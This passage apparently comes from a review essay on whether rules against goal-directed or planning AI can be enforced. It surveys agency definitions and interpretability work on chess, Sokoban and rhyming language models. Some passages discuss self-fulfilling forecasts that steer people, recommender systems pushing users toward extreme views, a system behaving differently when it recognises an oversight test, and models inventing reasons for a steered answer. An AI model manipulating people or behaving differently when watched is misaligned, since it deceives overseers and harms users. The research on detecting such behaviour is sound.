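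A model that learns from rewards in its prompt is an exception to that generalisation. Its weights are also frozen, but it switches to A after B stops giving rewards. It therefore seems to qualify as an agent, as long as its prompt includes the new results.

The predictor adapts as well, since the player it is watching will also switch to A. To separate the two cases, Kenton and colleagues also check whether the system would still adapt if its output had no effect. If an overseer disconnects the lever-pulling model, so that prizes arrive equally often whichever lever it pulls, its record will give it no reason to prefer either lever, even if the overseer changes how often prizes arrive. The predictor's output never affected the payouts, but its forecasts still follow them, so it is not an agent with respect to the payouts.

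This is the most useful of the formal definitions for the world-state rule, because it closely matches the question of why a model chooses an output. It also describes an experiment, but the results depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller leaves out the true goal but includes one of its causes, the method will identify the cause as the goal.

### A measure of goal-directedness

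MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the yes-or-no question with a number. They measured how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. For a single choice among k options, the score is

G = the largest value, over all b, of the average of ln P_b(choice) − ln(1/k)

where P_b gives the choices of an imaginary player who pursues the goal with competence b. Including every level of competence allows a clumsy system to count as goal-directed.

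In their example, a mouse can go left or right and sees where some cheese is. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores ln 2, or about 0.69, and one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19. For the levers, take the goal to be the payout. A model that always pulls B, the lever with the higher expected payout, scores 0.69 on this choice. With Thompson sampling it scores

0.76 × ln 0.76 + 0.24 × ln 0.24 + ln 2 ≈ 0.14

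A model that always pulled A would also score 0.69, because consistently avoiding money is as unlikely to happen by accident as consistently getting it. This is probably an advantage for a rule against steering the world.

MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system scores zero for goal-directedness toward any goal it cannot affect. The predictor scores zero for the payout as long as nobody acts on its forecast, but the same weights can score up to 0.69 when their output moves a lever. The predictor does affect the accuracy of its forecast, so if the overseer measures accuracy instead of payout, the harmless predictor looks strongly goal-directed.

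The measure also has practical limits. The overseer must run different policies in the environment, which is much harder in an economy than in a simple task with levers. Two almost identical policies can receive very different scores if a difference in their first step leads them into different situations. A low score may also mean only that the overseer chose the wrong goal to measure. MacDermott and colleagues thought that reading a network's algorithm from its weights might eventually avoid some of these problems, but they considered measures of behaviour more practical for now.

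### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The predictor is harmless partly because the player never sees its forecast. Suppose the player would prefer B without a forecast, but now reads the forecast before choosing. If the player always follows a forecast of A and follows a forecast of B only 80% of the time, A is the forecast most likely to come true. A model that forecasts A for this reason has chosen its output for its effect on the player, and breaks the world-state rule even though it was only asked to be accurate.

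Whether training encourages this depends on the source of the data. A model trained on old records of players who saw no forecasts gains nothing by influencing players. But if the developers keep training it on the results of published forecasts, they reward it for announcing A. The same applies to the share-price forecaster that one commenter defended in 2019 as having a passive relationship to the world. That defence is sound only if traders do not react to the forecasts, or if the model ignores their reactions when choosing what to forecast.

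Kenton and colleagues analyse a similar case. Recommendation systems may push people towards extreme views because extreme views make clicks easier to predict. One proposed remedy was to reward the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of for real clicks. But if developers build the user model from data on how people behaved after seeing recommendations, the model will reflect how recommendations change opinions. A change in how people react would then alter the predicted clicks and therefore the system's policy. By the definition in "Discovering Agents", such a system influences its users in a goal-directed way, even though its reward is only a prediction.

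It is unclear whether Demski's exemption for totally myopic systems covers a model that only answers questions, because in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* he was unsure how to define "totally myopic". The forecast of A illustrates the difficulty. It extends only to the next pull, but it is scored only after the player has reacted.

### Text and code as part of the world

Song and colleagues describe text generation in the standard terms of reinforcement learning, where the state is all the text so far and each new token is an action that changes it. If "the state of the world" includes this state, every language model acts on the world with every token, and a model that chooses a word to make a sentence grammatical breaks the rule. MacDermott and colleagues likewise warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative,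 because with a broad enough choice of goals, any system without randomness gets the maximum score for goal-directedness towards its own actions.

Excluding all text would make the rule too weak. A solution to the Game of 24 has little effect outside the conversation, but text can also be a command that deletes files or a message that persuades somebody to send money. The effect depends on whether the text goes, for example, to a program that checks arithmetic and returns a score or to a computer that can carry out commands on a company's files.

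Simulations fall in between. Song and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 mini on ScienceWorld, a text game in which a player moves through rooms and performs science experiments. With rewards from earlier attempts in its prompt, the model eventually did about 20% better than with the other methods. Its actions changed only a simulated laboratory, so a sensible rule would permit them. If the same commands controlled real equipment, the model would break the rule even though its behavior was the same.

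When a program scores a model's story, a high reward means only that the program calculated a high number, but when a person scores it, the model can increase its reward by changing what that person believes, including about the model. A rule that lists protected parts of the world, such as files, bank accounts and people's opinions, would treat these two cases differently. People would have to keep adding to the list, because nobody can anticipate every tool that somebody might connect to a model.

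### A harmless predictor in an agent loop

Many systems that act on the world consist of a language model in a loop. A program sends the model a description of the situation, carries out the action in its reply, adds the result to the prompt and repeats. In the two-lever example, the program could ask the model which lever a skilled player would pull next, and then pull it. The model might only be predicting an imaginary player's choices, but the whole system would still find the better lever and switch when that lever stopped giving rewards.

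Under a strict reading of the world-state rule, this model complies because it chooses each output to describe the player accurately. But under that reading, a company could easily evade the rule by rewriting every instruction to its agent as a request for a prediction, without having to change the agent's actions or their consequences. To prevent this, the rule has to cover the loop.

A learning algorithm may also be split between a model and the code that calls it in a loop. In the one successful set-up of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, ordinary code calculated the average rewards and GPT-4 chose the button. Inspecting only the model or only the code would miss part of the algorithm.

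### Weights alone or the whole system

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) try to identify agency formally from the machine alone. They ask whether a machine's internal states can be interpreted as beliefs about a decision problem in which it sees only part of the situation. The answer does not depend on the machine's real surroundings or the process that created it. Even a machine without outputs, which affects nothing outside itself, can be interpreted as influencing the hidden part of the situation. This may be a reasonable theory of agency, but it does not suit the world-state rule, which is about real effects.

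A regulator could instead forbid any weights that would steer the world given some prompt and some set of tools. This would cover the transformers of Laskin and colleagues and GPT-4.1. It would probably also cover any model that predicts skilled people well, because the model could act skillfully by doing what it predicts they would do next. The world-state rule would then lose its advantage over the broad ban, because it would forbid nearly as many useful models.

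The rule therefore makes sense only when applied to a model together with its prompt, tools and feedback. An overseer could test such a system with experiments that follow from Kenton and colleagues' definition. The overseer would first change the consequences of the system's actions, let it observe the results, and check whether it adapts. The next step would be to disconnect the system's outputs and check whether the adaptation disappears. Neither step requires looking inside the model, but both are harder outside a simulation, and a system that recognised the test could behave differently during it.

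Examining the model's internals could still help to identify its goal. If a probe found an estimated payout for each lever, the overseer could use activation patching to swap the two estimates. If the model then switched from lever B to lever A, that would show that the estimates guide its choice. But a predictor would switch its forecast in the same way, so the overseer would have to read the surrounding program to see whether the output moves a lever.

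Approval would lapse whenever the set-up changed. An approved forecaster would need a new check if someone gave it a payment tool or published its forecasts to the people it describes. A developer who releases a model's weights cannot carry out these checks, because other people will write the prompts and connect the tools.

Even when an overseer can apply the rule, it forbids a great deal, including behaviour that users want. For example, a coding agent that edits a file so that a test will pass chooses its output for its effect on the file, as its user wants. An exemption for effects that the user has requested would permit the agent, but the overseer would then have to judge whether the system pursues the right effects, a judgement the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

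## Chess and Sokoban networks that look ahead

The transformers that learn from rewards in their prompts might improve just by repeating actions that were rewarded, without predicting what will happen next. This is harder in chess and in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, because a good move often depends on what it makes possible several moves later. Researchers have found representations of future moves inside networks trained on each game. These are the clearest cases of training producing something like a search over future states.

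### Future moves inside a chess network

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network, which suggests moves, with a conventional search program, which runs the network again on the positions those moves lead to. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone, which chooses a move in a single forward pass. The network is a transformer with 109 million weights. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so every square has its own activations. Even without the search program, it has a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

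The researchers did not expect look-ahead in every position, because rules of thumb are often enough. They started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a recorded best line of play for both sides. They discarded the puzzles that a weaker version of Leela could solve, since those might not require look-ahead. They also discarded the ones that Leela itself failed to solve, because they would not have known which line to look for inside it. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

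In one position, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela gives up the knight because of the checkmate, its activations for h4 should influence its choice of the first move.

Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle they made a second board that differed in one small detail, such as a missing piece, chosen to strongly affect Leela's choice of move but hardly affect the weaker network's. They then copied activations from the altered board into the run on the original, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move ends (h4 in the example) was enough, on average, to cut the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. The altered square and the square where the first move ends also matter, as expected, but patching the most influential of the other 61 squares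 in each puzzle would on average have cut the probability only to about 37%.

One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Jenner and colleagues set the single attention weight linking the two squares to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this was enough to cut a probability of 50% to 18% or less, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 attention weights together. Other heads follow the moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook, and seem to compute what a piece could do after the third move.

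Finally, the researchers trained a probe to predict the third move from Leela's activations. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network.

Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares different lines of play, which they would call search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, used puzzles with two good lines, each of which Leela gave a probability of about 50%. Disrupting the third-move square of one line often made Leela more likely to start the other, as one would expect if it weighs the two lines against each other. Cruz also found signs of look-ahead to the fifth and seventh moves, though those for the seventh were faint, and that depth seemed near the network's limit.

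How Leela accounts for the opponent's replies is less clear. Cruz could decode these replies from the activations with probes, but patching did not show that they directly affect Leela's choice of move, as they would in a conventional chess search. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies may be obvious in most of these puzzles. Cruz concluded that the experiments could not distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

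### When look-ahead does not decide the move

A network can find the winning line and still play a different move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's final move-choosing step to the activations of each earlier layer to see which move the network would have played at that point. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the winning move was the top choice at some earlier layer but not in the final output. When they repeated the 2024 experiments on these puzzles, the look-ahead was working much as usual.

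The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87% of these puzzles, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. Its last layers increasingly favoured safe play. When Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations in layer 13 so that the network responded less to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. The training objective does not seem to be the cause, because Leela's network learns to imitate the results of a search program, and that program gave the right move 93% of its weight on average in these puzzles. The network had probably learned to play cautiously, which works well in ordinary games.

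Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, describe a similar failure in a newer Leela network. White could checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. They traced the error to the network giving too much weight to defence. They also found that the network processes candidate moves along largely parallel pathways, which fits Cruz's evidence that it considers more than one line.

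Leela looks ahead but can still miss a checkmate in two moves. An overseer who only watched it play might wrongly conclude that it cannot look ahead, and one who had found the look-ahead might wrongly expect it to play the checkmate. The broad ban forbids an internal search whether or not the search determines the output, so the missed checkmates are irrelevant to that rule. The world-state rule is about why a model chooses its output, so an overseer enforcing it would have to show both that Leela looks ahead and that the look-ahead decides the move.

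### Grandmaster play without a search program

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained transformers to predict the evaluations of Stockfish, a leading chess engine that relies on search. They took positions from 10 million human games and gave Stockfish a twentieth of a second to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, which produced 15.3 billion estimates. Their largest transformer, with 270 million weights, reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast games on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles.

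The network cannot have memorised the answers, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data. But it could have learned general judgements, such as how dangerous an arrangement of pieces tends to be, and applied them to new positions. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by the Leela team, describes the work as distilling a search-based algorithm into a transformer. That phrase could describe either a network that has stored the results of search or one that has learned to search.

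A transformer might carry out the steps of a search from layer to layer, in which case more layers would help. Ruoss and colleagues considered this possibility and compared small networks that had the same number of weights but different numbers of layers. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers, 40.5% with four, 79.5% with eight and 81.3% with sixteen, and it fell slightly with 32. Depth matters, but it could help a network make better judgements without any search. Jenner and colleagues point out that Ruoss and colleagues' transformer resembles Leela's network in design and strength and may also look ahead, though they did not test it.

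The transformer does not keep to a plan from move to move. It gives every certain win the same top score, so it may start towards one checkmate, switch to another on the next turn, and fail to win. Ruoss and colleagues dealt with this by having Stockfish choose the move whenever the five best moves all looked almost certain to win. Because the transformer receives only the current position and has no record of any earlier plan, this weakness does not rule out that it looks several moves ahead within each forward pass.

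Even this system does a little search outside the network, where a program runs the transformer once for every legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate. The program compares candidates by an explicit score, so it meets the 2019 definition of an optimizer, although it looks only one move ahead. The researchers also trained networks that name a move directly. With these, the program no longer compares moves, but the network may or may not do so internally. A developer could therefore move a search into or out of the network without changing the system's purpose.

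Full search programs still make chess engines stronger. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, Leela's move-choosing network scored 2292 without search, close to their transformer's 2299, while Leela with search scored 2858. A ban on search would therefore make chess engines noticeably weaker, but a network without a search program can already beat nearly all human players.

### How a plan forms in Sokoban

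In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. Boxes cannot be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, without being given a model of how the game works. Its network carries a memory from one move to the next, with separate activations for each square, and runs its three layers three times before every move.

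Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. For each square, they trained one probe to predict which direction the next box to leave it would move, and another to predict the direction from which the agent would next enter it. Both could also predict "never". Each probe used only the agent's 32 activations at that square, yet predicted much better than a probe given the raw board. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the arrows first followed a blocked route and then changed to a longer one that worked. The predictions became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait before its first move.

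In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained a network of the same design and found that its activations predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Their agent sometimes walked in circles before an important push. Its plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times, so the walking apparently gave it more time to plan.

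Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of the mechanism. They found that a probe was unnecessary, because the network has channels, each with one number per square, that mark where a box should move in a particular direction. Suppose a box has to go two squares down and two to the right, with no walls in the way. The plan forms roughly as follows:

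1. The positions of the box and the target activate a few nearby squares in the "down" and "right" channels.
2. The network's weights spread this activation to neighbouring squares, so that routes grow forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Going straight gets more activation than turning.
3. Negative activations at walls and targets stop the routes from running too far.
4. Two routes appear, one that goes down first and one that goes right first. Channels for different directions suppress each other, so the slightly stronger route soon eliminates the other.
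5. Other channels work out how the agent must move to push the box along the winning route, and pick its next step.

The weights that extend a route can also remove it. In one level, a route growing backwards from the target went straight past the correct turning and hit a wall. The negative activation at the wall spread back along the dead end and weakened the route at the turning, where the alternative replaced it. To check this explanation, the researchers forced the activations at the wall to be positive, and the network kept a route through the wall.

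The Sokoban network builds several candidate routes and chooses between them using the strength of their activations as a score. This is much closer to the 2019 definition than the attention heads behind few-shot learning are. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that they have found a learned optimizer that acts as an agent. Their account is incomplete. For example, it does not explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another.

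They also found that the network's criterion for choosing routes differs slightly from its training reward. Training deducted 0.1 points for every step, but the activations that mark a route do not measure its length. Short routes normally win because they connect the box to the target sooner. When the researchers gave a 13-step route a head start, so that it and a 7-step route each had two squares left to complete, the network chose the longer one. Like the agent that learned to look for red things instead of doors, this network selects for something that usually coincides with what training rewarded, though here the difference adds only a few steps.

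### Writing a new plan into the network

Bush and colleagues also used their probes to change the agent's plans. For each possible answer k, such as "down" or "never", the probe has a list of weights wₖ, which it multiplies by the activations g at a square to get a score. To make the network represent that answer, the researchers added the weights to the activations:

g′ = g + wₖ

The probe's score for k then necessarily rises by ‖wₖ‖². That increase is not evidence about the network, so the test is whether the agent's behavior changes.

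The researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. At every step, they wrote "never" on squares along the short route. They also wrote the direction the agent should take on the first square of the long route, until the agent reached that square. In the examples they give, the agent formed a new plan along the long route and then followed it. Depending on the layer, the method successfully changed the agent's own route in 90% to 99% of cases and a box's route in 56% to 81%. With weights from untrained probes, it succeeded at most 34% of the time.

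The results were weaker in the 2024 experiments by Taufeeque and colleagues, who used harder levels. Changing a box's planned direction altered the agent's action as intended about half the time. The rate rose to 82.5% when they counted a case as a success if at least one of the three other directions worked. In many of the failures, the new direction would have pushed a box somewhere it could get stuck. When the researchers stopped intervening, the agent usually made a better plan and followed that instead. An overseer who edits a dangerous plan might therefore achieve little if the process that produced it is still working.

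### Why the researchers could find the plans

Chess and Sokoban take place on small boards with fixed rules, and both kinds of network have separate activations for each square. The researchers could also write down a plan before looking for one in the network, as the recorded best line in chess and as an arrow on each square in Sokoban. This gave them specific predictions to test, such as that Leela would store information about a future move on the square where that move ends.

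When a language model plans a fundraising campaign, there is no board, and nobody has a complete list of the plans it might make. Simple written tasks are closer to board games in this respect. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read an upcoming rhyme from the activations of several language models, but only one of the models they tested clearly used that information at the point where they looked for a plan.

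If patching h4 had made no difference, the experiment would have shown only that Leela does not store important information about the checkmate on that square. The Sokoban research did produce a negative result. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that their network did not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest value. They had not been able to find a value for each plan with a probe, and the benefit of extra thinking time did not match the work a standard search algorithm needed. The 2025 study examined the same network and found competing routes, with activation strengths that acted much like values. An inspector who approved the network based on the 2024 evidence would have approved one of the best examples of a learned optimizer.

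### Game boards under the three rules

The broad ban forbids the Sokoban agent. It probably also forbids Leela's network, given the evidence that it compares alternative lines of play. Whether it forbids the transformer trained on Stockfish's estimates depends on how that network chooses its moves, which can't be determined from how well it plays. There is little reason to forbid any of the three, since they can do nothing worse than lose a game. Those that search belong in Hubinger's buffer of harmless models, along with the regression transformers.

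How the world-state rule applies to these networks depends on whether a game board is part of the world. The Sokoban agent chooses its moves for their effect on boxes that exist only in a computer's memory. Like the simulated laboratory in ScienceWorld, these boxes should not count as part of the world, but real crates would count if the same network pushed them around a warehouse. A chess program that plays against itself changes nothing that matters, but it does affect the world if somebody secretly uses it to win prize money. An overseer cannot tell which of these situations applies just by finding the plan inside the network.

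The Sokoban network could also fail the test of adaptation based on Kenton and colleagues' definition, even though it plans dozens of steps ahead. Bush and colleagues found that their agent changed its plans when walls appeared or disappeared. But the network's knowledge of what a push does is built into its weights, so if a push started moving boxes sideways, the network would probably go on planning as before.

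Under the horizon rule, the result depends on whether the limit is measured in moves or in time. A limit of ten moves would permit the look-ahead found in Leela and forbid the Sokoban agent's 50-step plans. A limit of one day would permit both, because a game takes only minutes. The transformer trained on Stockfish's estimates is harder to classify. It rates each move by the chance of winning a game that may last dozens more moves, but it might do so without representing those later moves. If the rule covers only explicit plans, a network could pursue a distant goal through stored ratings and still comply.

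An overseer can measure the horizon of these networks better than that of most models, by checking how far ahead a probe can predict their moves. The probe's accuracy declines gradually with distance, so the overseer has to decide how accurate it must be for a move to count as part of a plan. The horizon can also change after the inspection. Taufeeque and colleagues increased the weights that maintain and extend the Sokoban network's routes by 20%, without further training. The network, which had failed on zigzag levels wider than 15 squares, could then solve levels up to 25 squares wide.

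## Language models that plan a rhyme

Rhyming couplets make a language model's planning easier to study. The second line has to rhyme with the first, so researchers know where a planned word would appear and roughly how it would sound. They can also check whether the model prepares for that word, because a line that ends in "rabbit" usually needs different words in the middle from one that ends in "habit". The plans researchers have found this way reach only a few words ahead, but they are among the best documented in ordinary text generation.

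### Choosing the rhyme before the line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found "rabbit" represented in the activations at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected the model to improvise the line and wait until the end to choose a word that rhymed and made sense.

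The researchers found this with a method that does not require deciding in advance what to look for. Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for the model's neuron layers, made of 30 million "features". Few features are active at once, and many respond to one recognisable thing, such as the word "rabbit" or a particular rhyme. The researchers then traced which features strengthened which others to produce an output, and drew the result as a diagram called an attribution graph. The graph describes the substitute, which imitates the original imperfectly and copies its attention patterns without explaining them, so the researchers tested their conclusions by strengthening or weakening features in Claude itself.

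In this couplet, the sound of "grab it" activated features for both "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The earlier words changed too, because the "rabbit" features had been promoting "like", which sets up the comparison. The researchers also suppressed both words and injected "green", which affected the last word only if they did it at the line break. When they injected "rabbit" or "green" into a sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. A poem about moonlight, for example, ended a line with a meadow's "verdant green". Changing the planned word also changed the words leading up to it, which is much stronger evidence of planning than a probe could provide.

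Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, Claude may not have planned, or the features may have missed the plan. Across all kinds of prompts, the graphs provided satisfying insight about a quarter of the time, and even then they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. The researchers warn that if their method found no problem in a model, this would be only very modest evidence that the model is safe.

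### The same couplet without a plan

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the same first line to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights. The model responded with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which also rhymes.

The researchers used two criteria to decide whether the model had planned a later word. First, the word must be among those that a feature active early on promotes most. Second, suppressing that feature must remove the later word from the text and change both the next word and at least one word in between. If a feature meets both criteria, the model is planning. If the feature promotes the later word but affects it only when the model produces it, the model is improvising. They used the label "can't say" for ambiguous cases, such as when the later word already appears in the prompt or when suppressing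 the feature turns the output into nonsense.

Testing every feature at every position would take about 4 million experiments per prompt, so Nainani and colleagues first isolated the features that mattered most for each next word, then tested them in groups. None of the features they tested for the couplet met both criteria. Some features responded to sounds such as "et" and others to words of compulsion such as "must", and these cues combined to produce "habit" only at the last step.

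The model did plan in some programming tasks. The researchers could label only 24 of the 60 short Python problems it solved correctly, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. In one problem, it had to sort pairs of school subjects and marks by the mark. Python counts from zero, so the mark is item 1 in each pair. A feature favouring "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket without giving a rule, and the program failed its test. This suggests planning, but anything that replaced the comma with a closing bracket would also have removed the later "1". The second criterion therefore cannot fully separate a plan for a later word from a choice about the next one.

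The researchers also tested a version of Gemma without instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions. It solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. It still planned, but sometimes towards the wrong target. One task asked for the tetrahedral numbers (1, 4, 10, 20 and so on), which follow the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. The untuned model had features for the "2" in this formula, but also features for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, the model produced the correct formula. Although 24 tasks are a small sample, instruction tuning seems to improve the choice between plans rather than create the ability to plan. If so, a developer could not comply with a ban on planning simply by leaving this training out.

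### Knowing the rhyme and preparing for it

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) divides planning into two parts. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words that lead up to it. For example, a model writing "The capital of Texas is Austin" might represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", but it would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so it would not be planning backward. Hanna and Ameisen require causal evidence of both parts. They reject probes as sufficient evidence because a probe could predict many future numbers from a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which takes no planning.

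Researchers tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion weights. One prompt was "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to expect "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Suppressing the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely, and amplifying them where a model had failed made "an" much more likely. So these models plan in both senses, but only as far as the word after next.

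Couplets were harder, and the largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, mostly by retrieving the sound it had to match from the first line as it neared the end of the second. When the researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those for another sound, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. Some of the words before the rhyme also changed, but with the new features still in place, the model was just as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original words. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models mostly plan couplets forward but not backward, although the largest sometimes prepares for a short phrase such as "in the night".

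They suggest that ordinary training gives a model little reason to plan backward. If the model fails to predict "an", it still sees "an" in the training text and can then predict "accountant". A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own output has to continue from its own mistakes, so it may have more reason to plan.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They describe this kind of planning as universal in the 23 open models they tested, which had 1 to 32 billion weights and included Qwen3 models. For each pair of rhymes, they calculated the average difference in activations between first lines ending in one rhyme and first lines ending in the other. Adding this difference at a single position near the end of a first line steered the model towards the other rhyme. In one couplet, "Soaring above where true joy will sing"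 became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To test whether the models had written the middle of the line to lead to the rhyme, the researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model complete what was left. Every model supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, even though there was no longer anything to rhyme with. Lines written while a model was steered toward a new rhyme led to that rhyme at similar rates. The signs of planning were generally stronger in larger and instruction-tuned models.

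The two findings may be compatible. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and the new rhyme features in place, so the model may have been able to reach the new rhyme from almost any line, which would hide a slight preparation for it. Maar and colleagues removed both, so even a slight preparation became visible and counted as planning. Part of the effect could also come from the subject matter, since a first line that ends in "pain" makes a second line about suffering more likely, and such a line might end in "in vain" without any plan to rhyme.

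### Where the model keeps the rhyme

Ma and Rui applied two standards of evidence to the same 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Under the weaker standard, a position holds a representation compatible with a plan if a probe can predict the coming rhyme much better there than elsewhere. Under the stricter standard, the position is a planning site only if patching in activations from a line with a different rhyme changes the rhyme the model writes.

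Ma and Rui measured how much better a probe could read the rhyme at the line break than at the next word, and this advantage was greater in larger models. In Gemma 3, it grew from 11 percentage points with 1 billion weights to 38 with 27 billion. The largest Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, with 32 and 70 billion weights respectively, also showed a clear advantage, but those with up to 8 billion did not. In general text, however, probes used to predict eight tokens ahead did no better than guesses based on word frequencies.

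Patching gave different results. When Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the line break in every layer, Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme in 67% of completions. None of the other 13 models did so in more than 7%. Patching the last word of the first line worked in many more models, with success rates of 75% in the largest Llama model and 76% in the largest Qwen3 model. These models apparently use that word directly when producing a rhyme and make little use of the copy at the line break. In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads around layer 30 of 62 are mostly responsible for moving the rhyme information to the line break.

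The patching results rest on only five pairs of prompts, and they measure whether the last word rhymes, not whether the words before it prepare for the rhyme. Even Gemma-3-27B's planning site is therefore evidence only of forward planning. For Qwen3, the verdict depends heavily on the test:

| Test | Largest Qwen3 model tested | Evidence of planning? |
|---|---|---|
| Probe reads the rhyme at the line break (Ma and Rui) | 32 billion weights | Yes |
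| Patching the line break changes the rhyme (Ma and Rui) | 32 billion | No |
| Swapping rhyme features changes the last word (Hanna and Ameisen) | 14 billion | Yes, in about 40% of cases |
| The altered line makes the new rhyme easier to reach (Hanna and Ameisen) | 14 billion | No |
| The line suggests the rhyme without the first line (Maar and colleagues) | 32 billion | Yes, more often than chance |

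A rule against planning would have to specify which test applies. Otherwise, a developer who wanted approval could choose the second or fourth test, and a critic could choose the first or last.

### A newer model and longer texts

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) returned to the rabbit couplet with a newer Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. They trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The first copy received a higher reward when the reconstruction was more accurate. Its description of the activation at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit.

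The researchers then edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference to Claude's activations at the line break. Claude wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse", which no longer rhymes with "grab it". The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

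An overseer can read such descriptions without special training, but they are not always accurate. The description for the rabbit couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that each activation takes hundreds of tokens to describe, so checking every token of a long transcript this way is impractical.

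Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a plan for a whole chain of reasoning could extend much further than a plan for a rhyme. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used probes to look for such plans in Qwen3-32B and in a smaller model that they had trained on their 12 test tasks. In one task, the models counted step by step through a sequence to determine whether a digit appeared an even or odd number of times. After Qwen3-32B had counted the second-to-last digit, a probe could predict its final answer with only 51% accuracy, which is about chance. After the last digit, accuracy was 94%. Even in the smaller model, probes could accurately predict more than the next few tokens only on tasks with very regular reasoning. Xu and colleagues call this horizon myopic, though their probes could have missed a plan stored in a form the probes were not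 trained to read.

On easier questions, a model's answer can be settled before it writes out its reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five models, with 1.5 to 9 billion weights, yes-or-no questions such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible. They used a probe to predict the answer from the activations just before the written reasoning began. Given one case where the model would answer "yes" and one where it would answer "no", the probe identified which was which more than 90% of the time on most tasks, and between 69% and 88% of the time on logical deduction. When they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

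Cox and colleagues also pushed the model's activations towards the opposite answer. This often changed the answer, and the model sometimes invented reasons to support the new one, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. This resembles planning a rhyme on a larger scale, since the model writes towards an end already fixed. However, the researchers kept pushing the activations while the model reasoned, so the experiment does not show that the answer stored at the beginning controlled what followed.

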